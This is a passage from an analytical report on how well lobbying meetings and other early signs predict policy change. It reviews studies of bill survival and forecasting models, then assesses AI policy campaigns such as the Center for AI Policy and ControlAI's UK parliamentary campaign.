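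Student loans are one of the book's examples. Banks are better organised than students, and at the time they made government-guaranteed loans to students at almost no risk. The banks had already won most of what they wanted. In any given year, a new report or a crowded agenda might move the policy slightly towards either side. A researcher who compared the banks' spending with that year's policy changes would find no pattern and might wrongly conclude that the banks had no power.

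The model does fit some of the sharpest reversals in the sample. Unions had campaigned for years for rules to prevent workplace injuries from strain and repetitive movement. The Clinton administration issued the rules after the November 2000 election, and the new Republican-controlled Congress revoked them within months. The revocation followed a change in who controlled the decision, not a decline in the unions' lobbying ability.

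Still, the lack of correlation that the model explains would also appear if money had never mattered. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to study how policies began, or what happened after a group's resources rose or fell sharply. The model also applies less to a new field such as AI, where earlier lobbying has had less time to shape the rules, though companies may benefit from starting with few rules.

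### Is four years long enough?

Drutman (2010) disputes the conclusion that most lobbying achieves little in *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute. He argues that 40% is an astonishing success rate for Washington and might have passed 50% if the researchers had followed the issues for longer.

He is right that the period matters, but the 40% is the share of issues on which policy changed, not the share of lobbyists who succeeded, since most issues had lobbyists on both sides. His guess about a longer study is plausible. Of the 68 issues with no change after two years, ten (about 15%) changed in the next two. If that rate had continued, policy would have changed on about half of all the issues after six years and 57% after eight. Baumgartner and colleagues are more pessimistic, because many of the remaining issues were at the edge of the agenda and showed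 no sign of advancing.

Drutman also suggests that balanced resources may show how expensive it is to take part. Groups that could not afford to become prominent do not appear in the comparison. Among those that do, money may not predict who wins because nearly every side has enough of it. A grant that gets an organisation into the debate could then matter a great deal, even if doubling it later would not.

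The original researchers have since returned to the 98 issues. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, examines whether the winners are still the winners and whether business has gained on citizen groups. The conference abstract gives no results, so the best evidence on these issues still covers only four years.

### Three measures of influence

Other researchers have surveyed organisations and compared their resources and tactics with their influence. The results depend heavily on how the researchers measure influence. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) tested this directly, using responses from 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy.

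The researchers asked each organisation to rate its own influence and to name others it considered influential. They also compared what organisations had requested in public consultations on two major laws with what parliament later adopted. This last measure, called preference attainment, shows whether organisations got what they asked for (lobbying success) but not whether they caused that result (influence).

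Organisations that rated themselves as influential tended to have a reputation for influence, though the agreement was modest. Reputation had no visible relationship with preference attainment. It was also very concentrated, with more than half of the organisations receiving no mentions and one receiving 118.

Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others named them more often, but they were slightly less likely to get what they had asked for. Each step up a seven-step budget scale was associated with about 5% lower odds of having a request granted. Richer organisations may have asked for things that were harder to get, which would lower their success rate without making them less influential.

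In the same survey, about 28% of the organisations had been able to enter the non-public parts of the parliament building, and 30% had taken part in committee hearings. Access to these parts of the building accounted for about 22% of the link between budgets and reputation, and 14% of the link between budgets and self-rated influence. It had no detectable role in preference attainment. These estimates are reliable only if the researchers measured everything that affects both access and influence, which they cannot test.

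A funder who asks experts which organisations are influential will mostly measure reputation. In the Swiss data, this method would favour well-funded organisations with access to parliament, but would do almost nothing to identify which organisations got the policies they wanted. Preference attainment is also flawed, because an organisation could score well on proposals that never took effect. Of the 44 proposals in the comparison, 18 came from the consultation on a climate law that parliament passed and voters then rejected.

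McKay (2012), an earlier study discussed by Oeri and colleagues, found that an organisation's economic resources explained hardly any of the differences in success, whether measured by preferences attained or by the lobbyists' own ratings. Several tactics predicted success, but only some of them, such as lobbying in several venues and making campaign contributions, were associated with having more money. This is encouraging for small organisations, although McKay compared only two variables at a time and so could not rule out that other factors explained these relationships.

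*Does Access Lead to Influence?* combines a large survey of interest groups with public data on their access to the European Commission. This should help to separate access from perceived power, but the published abstract gives no results. Logeart's finding that access is associated with somewhat more success therefore remains the better evidence on the Commission.

### Expert information and public opinion

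What organisations tell officials may matter more than how often they meet. In *Speaking for the People?*, Flöthe (2019) surveyed 380 organisations, companies and experts who had been active on specific policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Respondents reported how often they had used different kinds of argument and rated their own impact on an 11-point scale.

Those who used more expert information, such as evidence on costs or on whether a policy would work, reported more influence. Each additional point on a five-point scale of how much they used it was associated with about one more point of influence. Information about public preferences was associated with slightly less influence (about 0.4 points) once Flöthe adjusted for expert information and media attention. Without those adjustments it was associated with more influence, so it probably did not help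 much by itself.

Participants reported both the evidence they used and the impact they had, and an advocate who is proud of a campaign may overstate both. Flöthe therefore also checked whether policy had ended up matching what each participant wanted. The predicted chance of a match was 40% for those who relied mostly on public preferences and 73% for those who relied mostly on expertise. This supports the main result, but the pattern appeared only after adjusting for several other factors, and Flöthe advises caution.

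The result seems to conflict with Butler and Nickerson's experiment in New Mexico, where district survey results influenced legislators' votes, but the two studies examined different kinds of information. Flöthe's measure of information about public preferences combines claims of public support with appeals to fairness and moral principles. A survey of a legislator's own voters provides new information and is harder to dismiss than an advocate's claim that the public agrees.

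Flöthe also expected expert information to help more on regulatory issues, where officials should need it most, but found no such difference. If the main result holds, a think tank should gain more from improving its evidence than from collecting signs of public support, whatever the type of issue.

### One organisation on one side

None of these studies directly tests whether the number of meetings predicts outcomes. Baumgartner and colleagues counted allies. The Swiss survey asked only whether an organisation had used each tactic at any time in ten years, so an organisation with two meetings could have given the same answer as one with 200.

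The issue sample also includes only issues that a lobbyist named, so it has no cases without lobbying. It can show which of these issues changed, but not how many would have changed if nobody had lobbied. It probably undercounts issues that only agencies or courts dealt with, since the lobbyists interviewed worked mainly with Congress. It would probably also miss any proposal that an organisation quietly persuaded officials to drop before anyone else heard about it.

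Even a perfect sample of 98 issues would be too small to reliably measure what one organisation adds. Suppose a think tank had worked on a randomly chosen half of the issues and raised the chance of policy change on those from 30% to 40%. A gap of ten percentage points between two groups of 49 issues would often arise by luck, so the researchers would probably have found no statistically significant effect. But for a funder who cares about a major law, a ten-point increase in its chance of passing could be worth far more than the grant.

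## Signs that predict whether a bill or rule will change

Policy changed on 40 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. But a grant report is more likely to name a bill than an issue, and most bills fail. Researchers who study bills have tens of thousands of cases, so they can measure which early signs are associated with success and then test whether those signs also predict the outcomes of bills they left out of the original analysis.

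### How many bills become law

Members of Congress introduced nearly 70,000 bills between 2001 and 2015, and 2,513 of them, about 4%, became law (Nay 2016, *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*). The rate has since fallen. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 275 completed measures out of 19,315 for the 2023–2024 Congress, or 1.4%. These totals include resolutions, many of which cannot become law, so the rate for bills alone is somewhat higher.

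Bills about AI are no more likely to become law. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found 558 bills with AI in their titles across every Congress since 2015. Only 14 (2.5%) had become law, though Congress could still pass some of the newest before its current term ends in January 2027.

Most bills die in committee. In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012) collected 51,762 House bills from 1993 to 2011. Committees recommended 13.2% of them to the full chamber, where nearly 90% of recommended bills pass. The other chamber must then pass the bill too, which is difficult. The table uses official counts for January to August 2026 from the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026).

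| Stage | House bills | Senate bills |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 3,265 | 1,804 |
| Recommended by a committee of their own chamber | 323 | 150 |
| Passed by their own chamber | 291 | 77 |
| Passed by the other chamber | 20 | 21 |
| Became public law | 17 | 17 |

Some bills in the later rows date from 2025, so the table does not follow one group of bills from start to finish. Even so, the House passed 291 of its own bills in a period when the Senate passed only 20 House bills. If an organisation reports that the House has passed its bill, that is real progress, but the bill will still probably fail.

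State legislatures pass a much larger share of their bills. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) reports that state legislators introduce over 100,000 bills a year and enact more than 30%. In its data on about a million state bills, an average of 41% reached the floor for consideration by the full chamber. The figure was about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas but under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts. An organisation that got half of its bills to the floor would therefore have an impressive record in Massachusetts but a poor one in Colorado.

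Few of these failures involve a public defeat. CalMatters (2024) sorted about 2,400 failed California bills by how they failed. The largest group, 1,045 bills, ended in the "suspense file", where the two appropriations committees send bills that the ruling party wants to avoid. Committee chairs never scheduled a hearing for another 668, and authors withdrew 364. Only 27 failed because a majority of legislators did not vote. A campaign that counts friendly votes may therefore be preparing for a vote that is never held.

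### The sponsor and the committee

One of the best early signs is the party of the legislator who introduces the bill. In Yano and colleagues' data, a bill was roughly two to five times as likely to survive committee if its sponsor belonged to the majority party. In 1995 and 1996, House committees recommended 19.7% of bills from the Republican majority and 6.1% of those from Democrats. Nay also found that a majority-party sponsor greatly raised the predicted chance of enactment, especially for newly introduced bills. Bills whose sponsors had served more terms also did better.

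Whether a bill's sponsors sit on the committee handling it also helps predict whether it will reach the floor. Eidelman and colleagues ranked the features that best predicted this for state bills, and committee membership was among the top 20 in 33 of the legislatures they studied.

A committee's past record is a less reliable guide, even though committees differ widely in the share of bills they recommend. The House Appropriations Committee recommended about half of its bills, while Ways and Means, which handles taxes, recommended only 7%. But when Yano and colleagues added the committee's identity to their model, its predictions got worse. They suspect that patterns for particular committees do not carry over well from one Congress to the next.

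Sponsors also differ in how much they get done. In *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, Volden and Wiseman (2025) score each member of Congress on 15 measures of how many bills the member sponsors, how far those bills advance and how substantial they are. The average score in each chamber is 1. In the House of 2023–2024, minority members averaged 0.55, majority members 1.44 and committee chairs 2.47. The differences were smaller in the Senate, where the same groups averaged 0.88, 1.11 and 1.51.

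Because position matters so much, Volden and Wiseman also compare members with others of similar seniority and status. High scores tend to persist. Eight of the ten most effective Democratic senators were also in the top ten in the previous Congress, though this partly reflects who chaired committees. The scores measure what members have achieved, and Volden and Wiseman do not use them to forecast individual bills.

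Even an exceptional sponsor's bills usually fail. Senator Gary Peters, who had the highest score in the Senate at 10.6, introduced 152 bills. Fifteen became law, and Congress put much of the text of another ten into other laws. About five in six did not become law in either form.

The value of a powerful sponsor can also change over time. Committee chairs averaged 1.05 laws each in 2023–2024, the lowest figure in records going back to 1973. Volden and Wiseman, who keep those records, attribute the decline to party leaders taking power from committees. A model built on bills from the 1990s might therefore overestimate the chance that a chair's bill will become law.

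### Cosponsors

Bills with more cosponsors have somewhat better prospects in Nay's model, even after it accounts for the sponsor and the text. Bipartisan support is a less consistent sign. Eidelman and colleagues found that it ranked among the five most important sponsor features in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but below 200th in Hawaii, Minnesota, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and South Dakota.

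Volden and Wiseman point out that, apart from bills naming post offices, every Peters bill that became law had at least one Republican cosponsor. This is suggestive, but it would mean little if most of his failed bills also had Republican cosponsors.

A cosponsor who signs at a campaign's request may also be a weaker sign that a bill will pass than one who signs unprompted. Popular bills attract cosponsors, but if an organisation persuades five more legislators to sign, the bill may be no more popular with the leaders who schedule votes. The briefing experiments showed that outsiders can sometimes add cosponsors, but not that doing so helps a bill pass.

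### Who is for a bill and who is against it

Interest groups often take sides on a bill before any legislator votes on it. Congress does not require them to disclose their positions, but some states do. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) used such records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. They found that lobbying predicted what happened to bills, and that opposition was a stronger predictor than support.

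They also found that lobbying did not appear to change the votes of the committee members handling a bill, but it strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda. This fits the California figures, where chairs and party leaders stopped far more bills than recorded votes did.

Groups choose which bills to oppose, and this could bias the result in either direction. They have little reason to fight a bill that is certain to die, which should make opposed bills look more successful than average. Opposition predicts failure despite this, which makes it a more convincing sign. But a costly or badly drafted bill will attract opponents and might fail even if they stayed silent.

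For an AI bill, a list of the companies lobbying against it may be more useful than a list of its supporters, but a grantee has less reason to volunteer it. Funders can look it up in some states. In Wisconsin, lobbyists state their position on each bill and upload supporting documents (Reinvent Albany, 2026). Nebraska's online records also show positions. Idaho requires groups to report which items they lobbied on within spending bills.

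In *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, Serlin and You (2025) found that lobbying had only small effects on how members of Congress voted on environmental, health, immigration and trade bills. But the more groups lobbied a member on an issue, the more effective that member was at advancing bills on it. This may be partly because groups prefer to lobby members who are already effective. Some of the estimates suggest that more heavily lobbied members became less effective on other issues, as one would expect if using a lobbyist's help takes up staff time.

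### Bills that outside groups write

In California, a more specific sign is whether a bill has an outside sponsor. An outside organisation can write a bill and find a legislator to introduce it, and the official analysis of the bill may then list the organisation as its sponsor. According to *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), sponsored bills were 40% of those introduced between 1993 and 2014 but over 60% of those that became law, so they were at least 2.25 times as likely to become law as bills without an outside sponsor.

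The California Healthline article *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature* similarly reports that roughly half of lobbyist-sponsored bills became law in 2007–2008, compared with about 20% of bills that legislators wrote alone.

The way researchers find sponsors may exaggerate the difference. For KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*, reporters searched 20,214 bill analyses for phrases such as "sponsored by". If staff write an analysis only once a bill is due for a hearing, a group's bill that never got a hearing would not be counted as sponsored. Groups may also keep their names off bills they expect to fail.

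The groups also choose which bills to write and which legislators to ask to sponsor them. A trade association that proposes a minor fix to a licensing law and asks a committee chair to sponsor it should succeed more often than a think tank that proposes a new AI regulator. The gap in success rates therefore reflects these choices as well as any effect of the groups' drafting and lobbying.

### Coalitions of unlike organisations

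Several organisations can sign the same comment on a proposed agency rule, much as several legislators can cosponsor a bill. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), the political scientist Maraam Dwidar describes a study of such comments on about 350 rules proposed by some 90 federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar measured a comment's success by how much wording it shared with the final rule.

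Dwidar found that comments from coalitions shared more wording with the final rule when the members were different types of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group. Coalitions that combined Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage, and neither did those with more money or with business members.

As in Logeart's study, quotations from the draft could inflate this measure. Dwidar removed them by hand from about 225 comments, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.92. Quotations therefore probably don't account for most of the differences between coalitions, but comments could still match wording that the agency had planned for other reasons.

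Dwidar suggests that varied coalitions provide better information and that agencies take their agreement as a sign of credibility, because unlike groups find it hard to agree. If agencies do read agreement this way, the sign would lose value once funders rewarded it. An organisation could collect signatures from a union, a church and a software company for a letter that none of them had worked on, and agencies would learn to ignore such letters.

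### Clauses attached to a bill that must pass

Axios reported in *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) that the Congress of 2023–2024 had by far the fewest bills signed into law since at least the 1980s. Volden and Wiseman show that this count leaves out a lot of lawmaking. Congress often copies the text of smaller bills into large ones that it can hardly avoid passing, such as those that fund the government. In that Congress, the text was most often added to the annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act.

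Representative Don Bacon introduced 59 bills. None became law on its own, but Congress put most of the text of at least 11 into other laws. Senator Joni Ernst introduced 69 bills, and none of them became law on its own either, but large parts of four, including the AI ACCORD Act, became law inside other bills.

A simple count of enacted bills treats a bill as a failure even if its provisions became law as part of a larger bill. The 2.5% enactment rate for AI bills is therefore lower than the share of AI proposals that became law in some form, and a funder should check whether a "dead" bill passed as part of a larger one.

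Attachment to a must-pass bill is probably one of the best signs that a clause will become law. But Volden and Wiseman list only clauses that made it into laws, so their figures don't show how often sponsors' attempts to attach a clause succeed. Negotiators can drop a clause from the final text, or the larger bill can fail, as happened with the telephone tax repeal.

### How far models beat the base rate

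Statistical models combine many signs into one forecast. Yano and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a bill a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. They set the weights using 45,191 House bills from 1993 to 2008 and tested the model on 6,571 bills from the next Congress.

Predicting that every one of those bills would die in committee would have been wrong about 12.6% of the time. The model's error rate was about 11.8% with information about the sponsor and the date of introduction, and adding the bill's text lowered it to about 9.6%. The final model predicted that 434 bills would survive, and 314 (72%) did. Of the bills it predicted would die, 514 (about 8%) survived.

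Nay forecast the harder outcome, whether a bill would become law. For each of seven Congresses from 2001 to 2015, he trained models on earlier bills and tested them on that Congress's bills, 68,863 across all seven. Always predicting failure would be right 96% of the time, so Nay scored the models on the quality of their predicted probabilities rather than on accuracy.

One measure of how well a model predicts which bills become law is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the bill became law, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a 30% forecast for a bill that fails scores 0.3², or 0.09. Another measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen successful bill a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one.

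| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement on base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's past rate of enactment | 0.035 | – | 0.58 |
| Full model, bill as introduced | 0.029 | 17% | 0.85 |
| Full model, latest version of bill | 0.021 | 40% | 0.96 |

With data from a bill's introduction, the model ranks bills well but improves the probabilities only modestly. The text alone did not improve the Brier score at that stage. The model does much better with a bill's latest version, but 87% of bills never got past their original version. When a newer version exists, someone in Congress has usually already worked on the bill.

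The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, began as a short measure about housing taxes for members of the armed forces. Nay's model gave that version a 23% chance of becoming law. Congress then replaced the contents with 906 pages on health care, and the forecast rose to 60%. The fairly high early forecast was therefore for a different policy from the one that passed.

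Eidelman and colleagues found a similar gain in accuracy from later information when predicting whether a bill would reach the floor. Always guessing each state's more common outcome would have been right 68% of the time on average. Their model was right 86% of the time using information from around the time of introduction, and 94% of the time once it included amendments, committee decisions and other later events. They tested it on bills left out of the training data but from the same years. Nay, and Yano and colleagues, tested their models on a future session, which is harder to predict.

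Newer language models have not yet clearly beaten simple rules. Le and colleagues had them forecast whether 99 bills from several governments would pass, 38 of which did. Each score was the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills forecast correctly. A rule that used only whether a bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86. Language models that read the bill's text scored 0.80, and models that also had a record of earlier events scored 0.89. The difference between 0.86 and 0.89 is equivalent to two to four bills.

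Another method in the same study scored 0.96, but its models were trained after the outcomes of 64% of the bills were known, so their training data may have included some of the answers. The study's main models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may forecast better. To find out, researchers should test them on bills that are still pending.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, also produce forecasts. If a contract pays $1 when a bill becomes law and sells for 20 cents, the price implies about a 20% chance of passage. To judge such prices, researchers would have to check whether about a fifth of bills priced at 20 cents pass, and whether the prices are more accurate than a model like Nay's at the same date. A few correct forecasts on famous bills would not be enough, because traders mostly take an interest once a bill is in the news. In a market with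 little trading, a campaign could also raise the price cheaply by buying contracts.

### The best signs come late

Funders usually want a forecast while a grant could still affect the outcome. When a bill is introduced, with most of a campaign's work still ahead, the models improve on the base rate only modestly. Forecasts are much better once the bill has passed one chamber or its text is in the defence bill, but by then a new grant can change little. Libgober's evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests that outsiders may have the most influence before officials publish a proposal, when these models have no text to analyse.

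Late signs are still useful for some decisions. If a committee chair has refused a hearing and the session is almost over, an organisation can stop spending on the bill and look for a larger bill to attach it to.

| Sign | When it appears | Evidence that it predicts the outcome | How easy it is to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's party and committee seat | At introduction | Strong; Nay and Yano and colleagues tested models with these signs on later Congresses | Very hard, but an organisation can choose its sponsor |
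| Sponsor's past effectiveness | Before introduction | Moderate; high scorers often repeat | Very hard, but an organisation can choose its sponsor |
| Outside group named as the bill's sponsor | Early | Moderate; large gap, but only in California | Hard, though a group can leave its name off weak bills |
| Many cosponsors, or cosponsors from both parties | Weeks or months after introduction | Modest; varies by state | Fairly easy, because signing costs a legislator little |
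| Opposition from interest groups | Often before a hearing | Moderate; records from three states | Easy to leave out of a report, harder where states publish positions |
| Varied coalition commenting on a rule | Before comments close | Moderate; about 350 rules, judged by shared wording | Fairly easy to add names |
| Committee recommendation | Months after introduction | Strong for the next vote, much weaker for enactment | Very hard |
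| New version of the text | Late | Strong; Nay tested it on later Congresses | Hard |
| Text inside a must-pass bill | Late | Probably strong, but without a known success rate | Hard for the published text, easy to claim credit for |

### A bill that passes and an organisation that helped

Most of these signs help predict what will happen to a bill, but they don't show whether a particular organisation affected it. Suppose two organisations each worked on 20 House bills in 1995 and 1996 and had no influence on them. If one chose typical bills from the Republican majority and the other chose typical bills from Democrats, about four of the first organisation's bills would have survived committee, compared with about one of the second's. A funder comparing the two records would have preferred the first organisation only because it chose bills that were more likely to survive.

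A forecast can correct for this by estimating each bill's own baseline chance of success. If an organisation's bills succeed more often than a good model predicted, its choice of bills doesn't fully explain its record, but luck or an ally's work may. When each bill has only a few per cent chance of success, a funder would also need hundreds of bills to tell a good organisation from a lucky one.

A named sponsor on a California bill and shared wording in an agency rule are more useful signs because they connect a particular organisation to a particular text. They show that the organisation took part, but the legislature or agency might have adopted something similar without it.

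None of these studies of bills and agency rules compares the sign it studies with a count of meetings. A funder therefore cannot conclude from them that, say, a majority-party sponsor predicts success better than 200 meetings do. Logeart's EU data come closest, because they cover both meetings and the features of written comments, but the Commission has no bill sponsors or majority party. In the United States, the law does not require groups to report which legislators they lobby, so Serlin and You had to infer contacts from the campaign contributions of the groups' lobbyists.

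Researchers could ask organisations for dated records of their meetings with officials on every bill they worked on in one session, including those that failed. They could then add the number of meetings to a model that already includes the sponsor, the committee and known opponents, and check whether it better predicts what happens to bills in the next session.

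## AI policy campaigns and what their access produced

AI policy organisations have published far too little about their meetings for such a test. Two campaigns, one aimed at the US Congress and the other at the UK Parliament, have published how many meetings they held and an account of what followed. In both cases the numbers come from people who wanted the campaign to get more money, and neither case has a comparison group. They are best read as case reports, which can show that a campaign with plenty of access may still fail to get a law passed, but not how much difference access makes on average.

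### 406 meetings with Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers. It wanted Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. By May 2025 it had about ten staff and reported 406 meetings with congressional offices. Its executive director gave that figure in a public appeal for donations, when CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending at least $133,000 a month.

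The director also wrote that CAIP met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. CAIP held 406 meetings over nearly two years, or about 53 a quarter, so this can only be true of a few dozen offices, or of the later months. Either way, many of the meetings were repeat visits, and CAIP reached far fewer than 406 people.

In the appeal, the director conceded that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because refusing is more awkward than agreeing. The director therefore gave more weight to repeated meetings with senior staff and committee lawyers, who often contacted CAIP for advice, than to the number of meetings. The subsidy theory predicts this pattern when an organisation's help is worth having, but the only evidence for the pattern is CAIP's own account.

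CAIP's strongest claim was that three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills. For example, some edits gave a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills became law. CAIP's director blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, but they would probably have failed in any recent Congress. If each had a 2.5% chance of passing, the historical rate for AI bills, the chance that at least one would pass was about 7%. Their failure is therefore almost no evidence that the edits were bad or that CAIP was ineffective.

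Outsiders also cannot check the edits, because CAIP did not name the offices. Naming them would have broken Washington's norms of confidentiality. Some of CAIP's wording could have become law later inside a larger bill, but nobody can look for it without knowing which bills to search.

Congress produced two non-binding reports on AI during CAIP's first two years. According to CAIP's director, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared in them only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. The reports might have been even less sympathetic without CAIP, but after 406 meetings, its main concern was still not a normal part of what Congress wrote about AI. CAIP's model bill had also not found a powerful sponsor.

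When CAIP asked donors to fund its 2025 budget, it called its track record "strong" and political gridlock a "small risk". It also said that Republican control of Congress and the presidency made action on AI safety more likely. A donor who knew the base rates should have considered gridlock the most likely outcome. A few months later, CAIP's director explained to donors why nothing had passed.

CAIP closed in 2025 for lack of funds, after several large funders turned it down for reasons that remain in dispute. A former staff member later wrote that the most straightforward answer about its impact is "we don't really know". The same person described CAIP as built for future impact, which meant getting to know congressional staff and having a bill ready so that Congress could act quickly after a disaster or a scare.

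This is a reasonable strategy, and Congress has passed major laws this way, such as the Dodd–Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. But it makes an organisation's first two years almost impossible to judge, since a good organisation and a poor one would both have many meetings and no law. The strategy also works only if the organisation still exists when the crisis comes. Some staff knowledge and documents may survive, but most of the relationships behind those 406 meetings belonged to people who had to find other jobs.

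### 125 signatures in the UK

In December 2024, advisers at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, began writing to British parliamentarians they did not know. They offered a briefing on the risk of human extinction from AI and asked each parliamentarian to sign a public statement. Signatories describe superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

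García Martínez, one of those advisers, reports the early figures in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Over 70 parliamentarians had taken a briefing by mid-May 2025, and about one in three of them signed. Most knew little about AI. Because lawmakers are usually polite whatever they think, García Martínez advises campaigners to ignore compliments and look for actions, such as a signature or an introduction to a colleague.

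The later figures are from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They disclose this conflict of interest and say ControlAI could comment on their draft. They report more than 160 meetings and 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, with about three staff working on the UK Parliament. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

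The assessment gives a conversion rate of about 48.5%. This covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, and it excludes those who signed by email or before a meeting began. Dividing the 125 signatures by the 160 meetings gives 78%, which is far too high. If all 160 meetings had been with different unconvinced politicians, a 48.5% rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come some other way. Emails from members of the public, for example, may account for five to ten.

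The rate also excludes lawmakers who ignored the invitation. Those who agree to a 45-minute meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the warning than those who don't reply, so the rate doesn't show how often ControlAI would persuade a lawmaker picked at random.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could mean that the briefings got better. Or the growing list of names may have made signing feel safer, or the public may have become more concerned about AI. The two rates may not use the same definition.

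Still, ControlAI almost certainly caused most of these signatures. The statement was its own, and when it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Few campaigns have such a clear counterfactual. But signing is position-taking, and the roughly 46 MPs who signed make up 7% of the House of Commons. The assessment puts the share of all parliamentarians at 8.9%, but it seems to include the 32 signatories from outside Westminster in the numerator without including their legislatures in the denominator. The share for Westminster alone is about 6.6%.

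### Eight other British campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot. They conclude that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

Five of the eight campaigns are poor matches. One collected pledges from local councillors and another from voters. Two counted members of loose parliamentary groups, and the fifth was a faction of MPs who wrote open letters. The other three asked MPs to support a specific policy. Dividing each campaign's number of MPs by its length gives a rough comparison.

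| Campaign | MPs who signed | Length in months | MPs per month | What became of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | No binding law by May 2026 |
| Zero Hour (from 2020) | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 | Bill stalled |
| People's Pledge (from 2011) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | Referendum held in 2016 |
| The Big Ask (from 2005) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | Became law in 2008 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. It looks faster in the assessment because the total there includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI did have a harder task. The People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, an idea 61% of the public supported before the campaign launched, and its director had extensive political networks. ControlAI started with no contacts, and many MPs had never heard of its issue.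 The assessment is right that these differences matter, but there is no way to convert them into a number of signatures.

Another problem is that all eight campaigns were well known and relatively successful. That makes them a demanding test of ControlAI's speed, but a funder who wants to know how often campaigns with many signatures change the law would also need data on forgotten ones.

The most encouraging example is the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed an early day motion calling for the law. An early day motion is a formal statement that MPs can sign but that the House almost never debates. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign launched, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. By the time of the announcement, the leader of the opposition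 had also called for a bill, so the government had little reason to expect a fight over it. The campaign may well have helped win the opposition leader's support, but the signatures were only one of the changes that preceded the announcement.

Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI. Since 2020 it has won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers for its Climate and Nature Bill. The Commons debated the bill in January 2025, but the government did not support it, and MPs voted 120 to 7 to adjourn the debate. The bill did not become law. The seven votes understate its support, because few MPs attend Friday debates on backbenchers' bills and some of the original signatories had left Parliament. Even so, a campaign with the support of about four times as many MPs as ControlAI could not get its bill past a government that opposed it.

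### What happened to the "kill switch"

ControlAI's signatures led to activity in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

The amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), would have allowed ministers to be given "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. A minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and companies could have challenged certain enforcement measures in the High Court. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. Computer Weekly noted that the government had not endorsed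 the proposal.

The assessment treats NC12 as evidence that ControlAI's approach was starting to produce results beyond signatures. On 3 June, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) still listed it as "No decision". The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that the Commons discussed it on 16 June, together with dozens of other proposals, and that Sobel spoke.

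MPs never voted on NC12, which is not among the three amendments that Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists as going to a vote. The government defeated all three, including one by 246 votes to 162, and the bill then passed the Commons without NC12. The 46 or so MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement therefore never had to choose between the statement and their party. Even if they had all voted for NC12, it would have needed about 200 more votes to pass, because the government was winning with around 250.

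Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that peers had revived the kill switch proposal in the House of Lords. The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. Days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support another proposal by Sobel, a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government answered that this was not the right approach.

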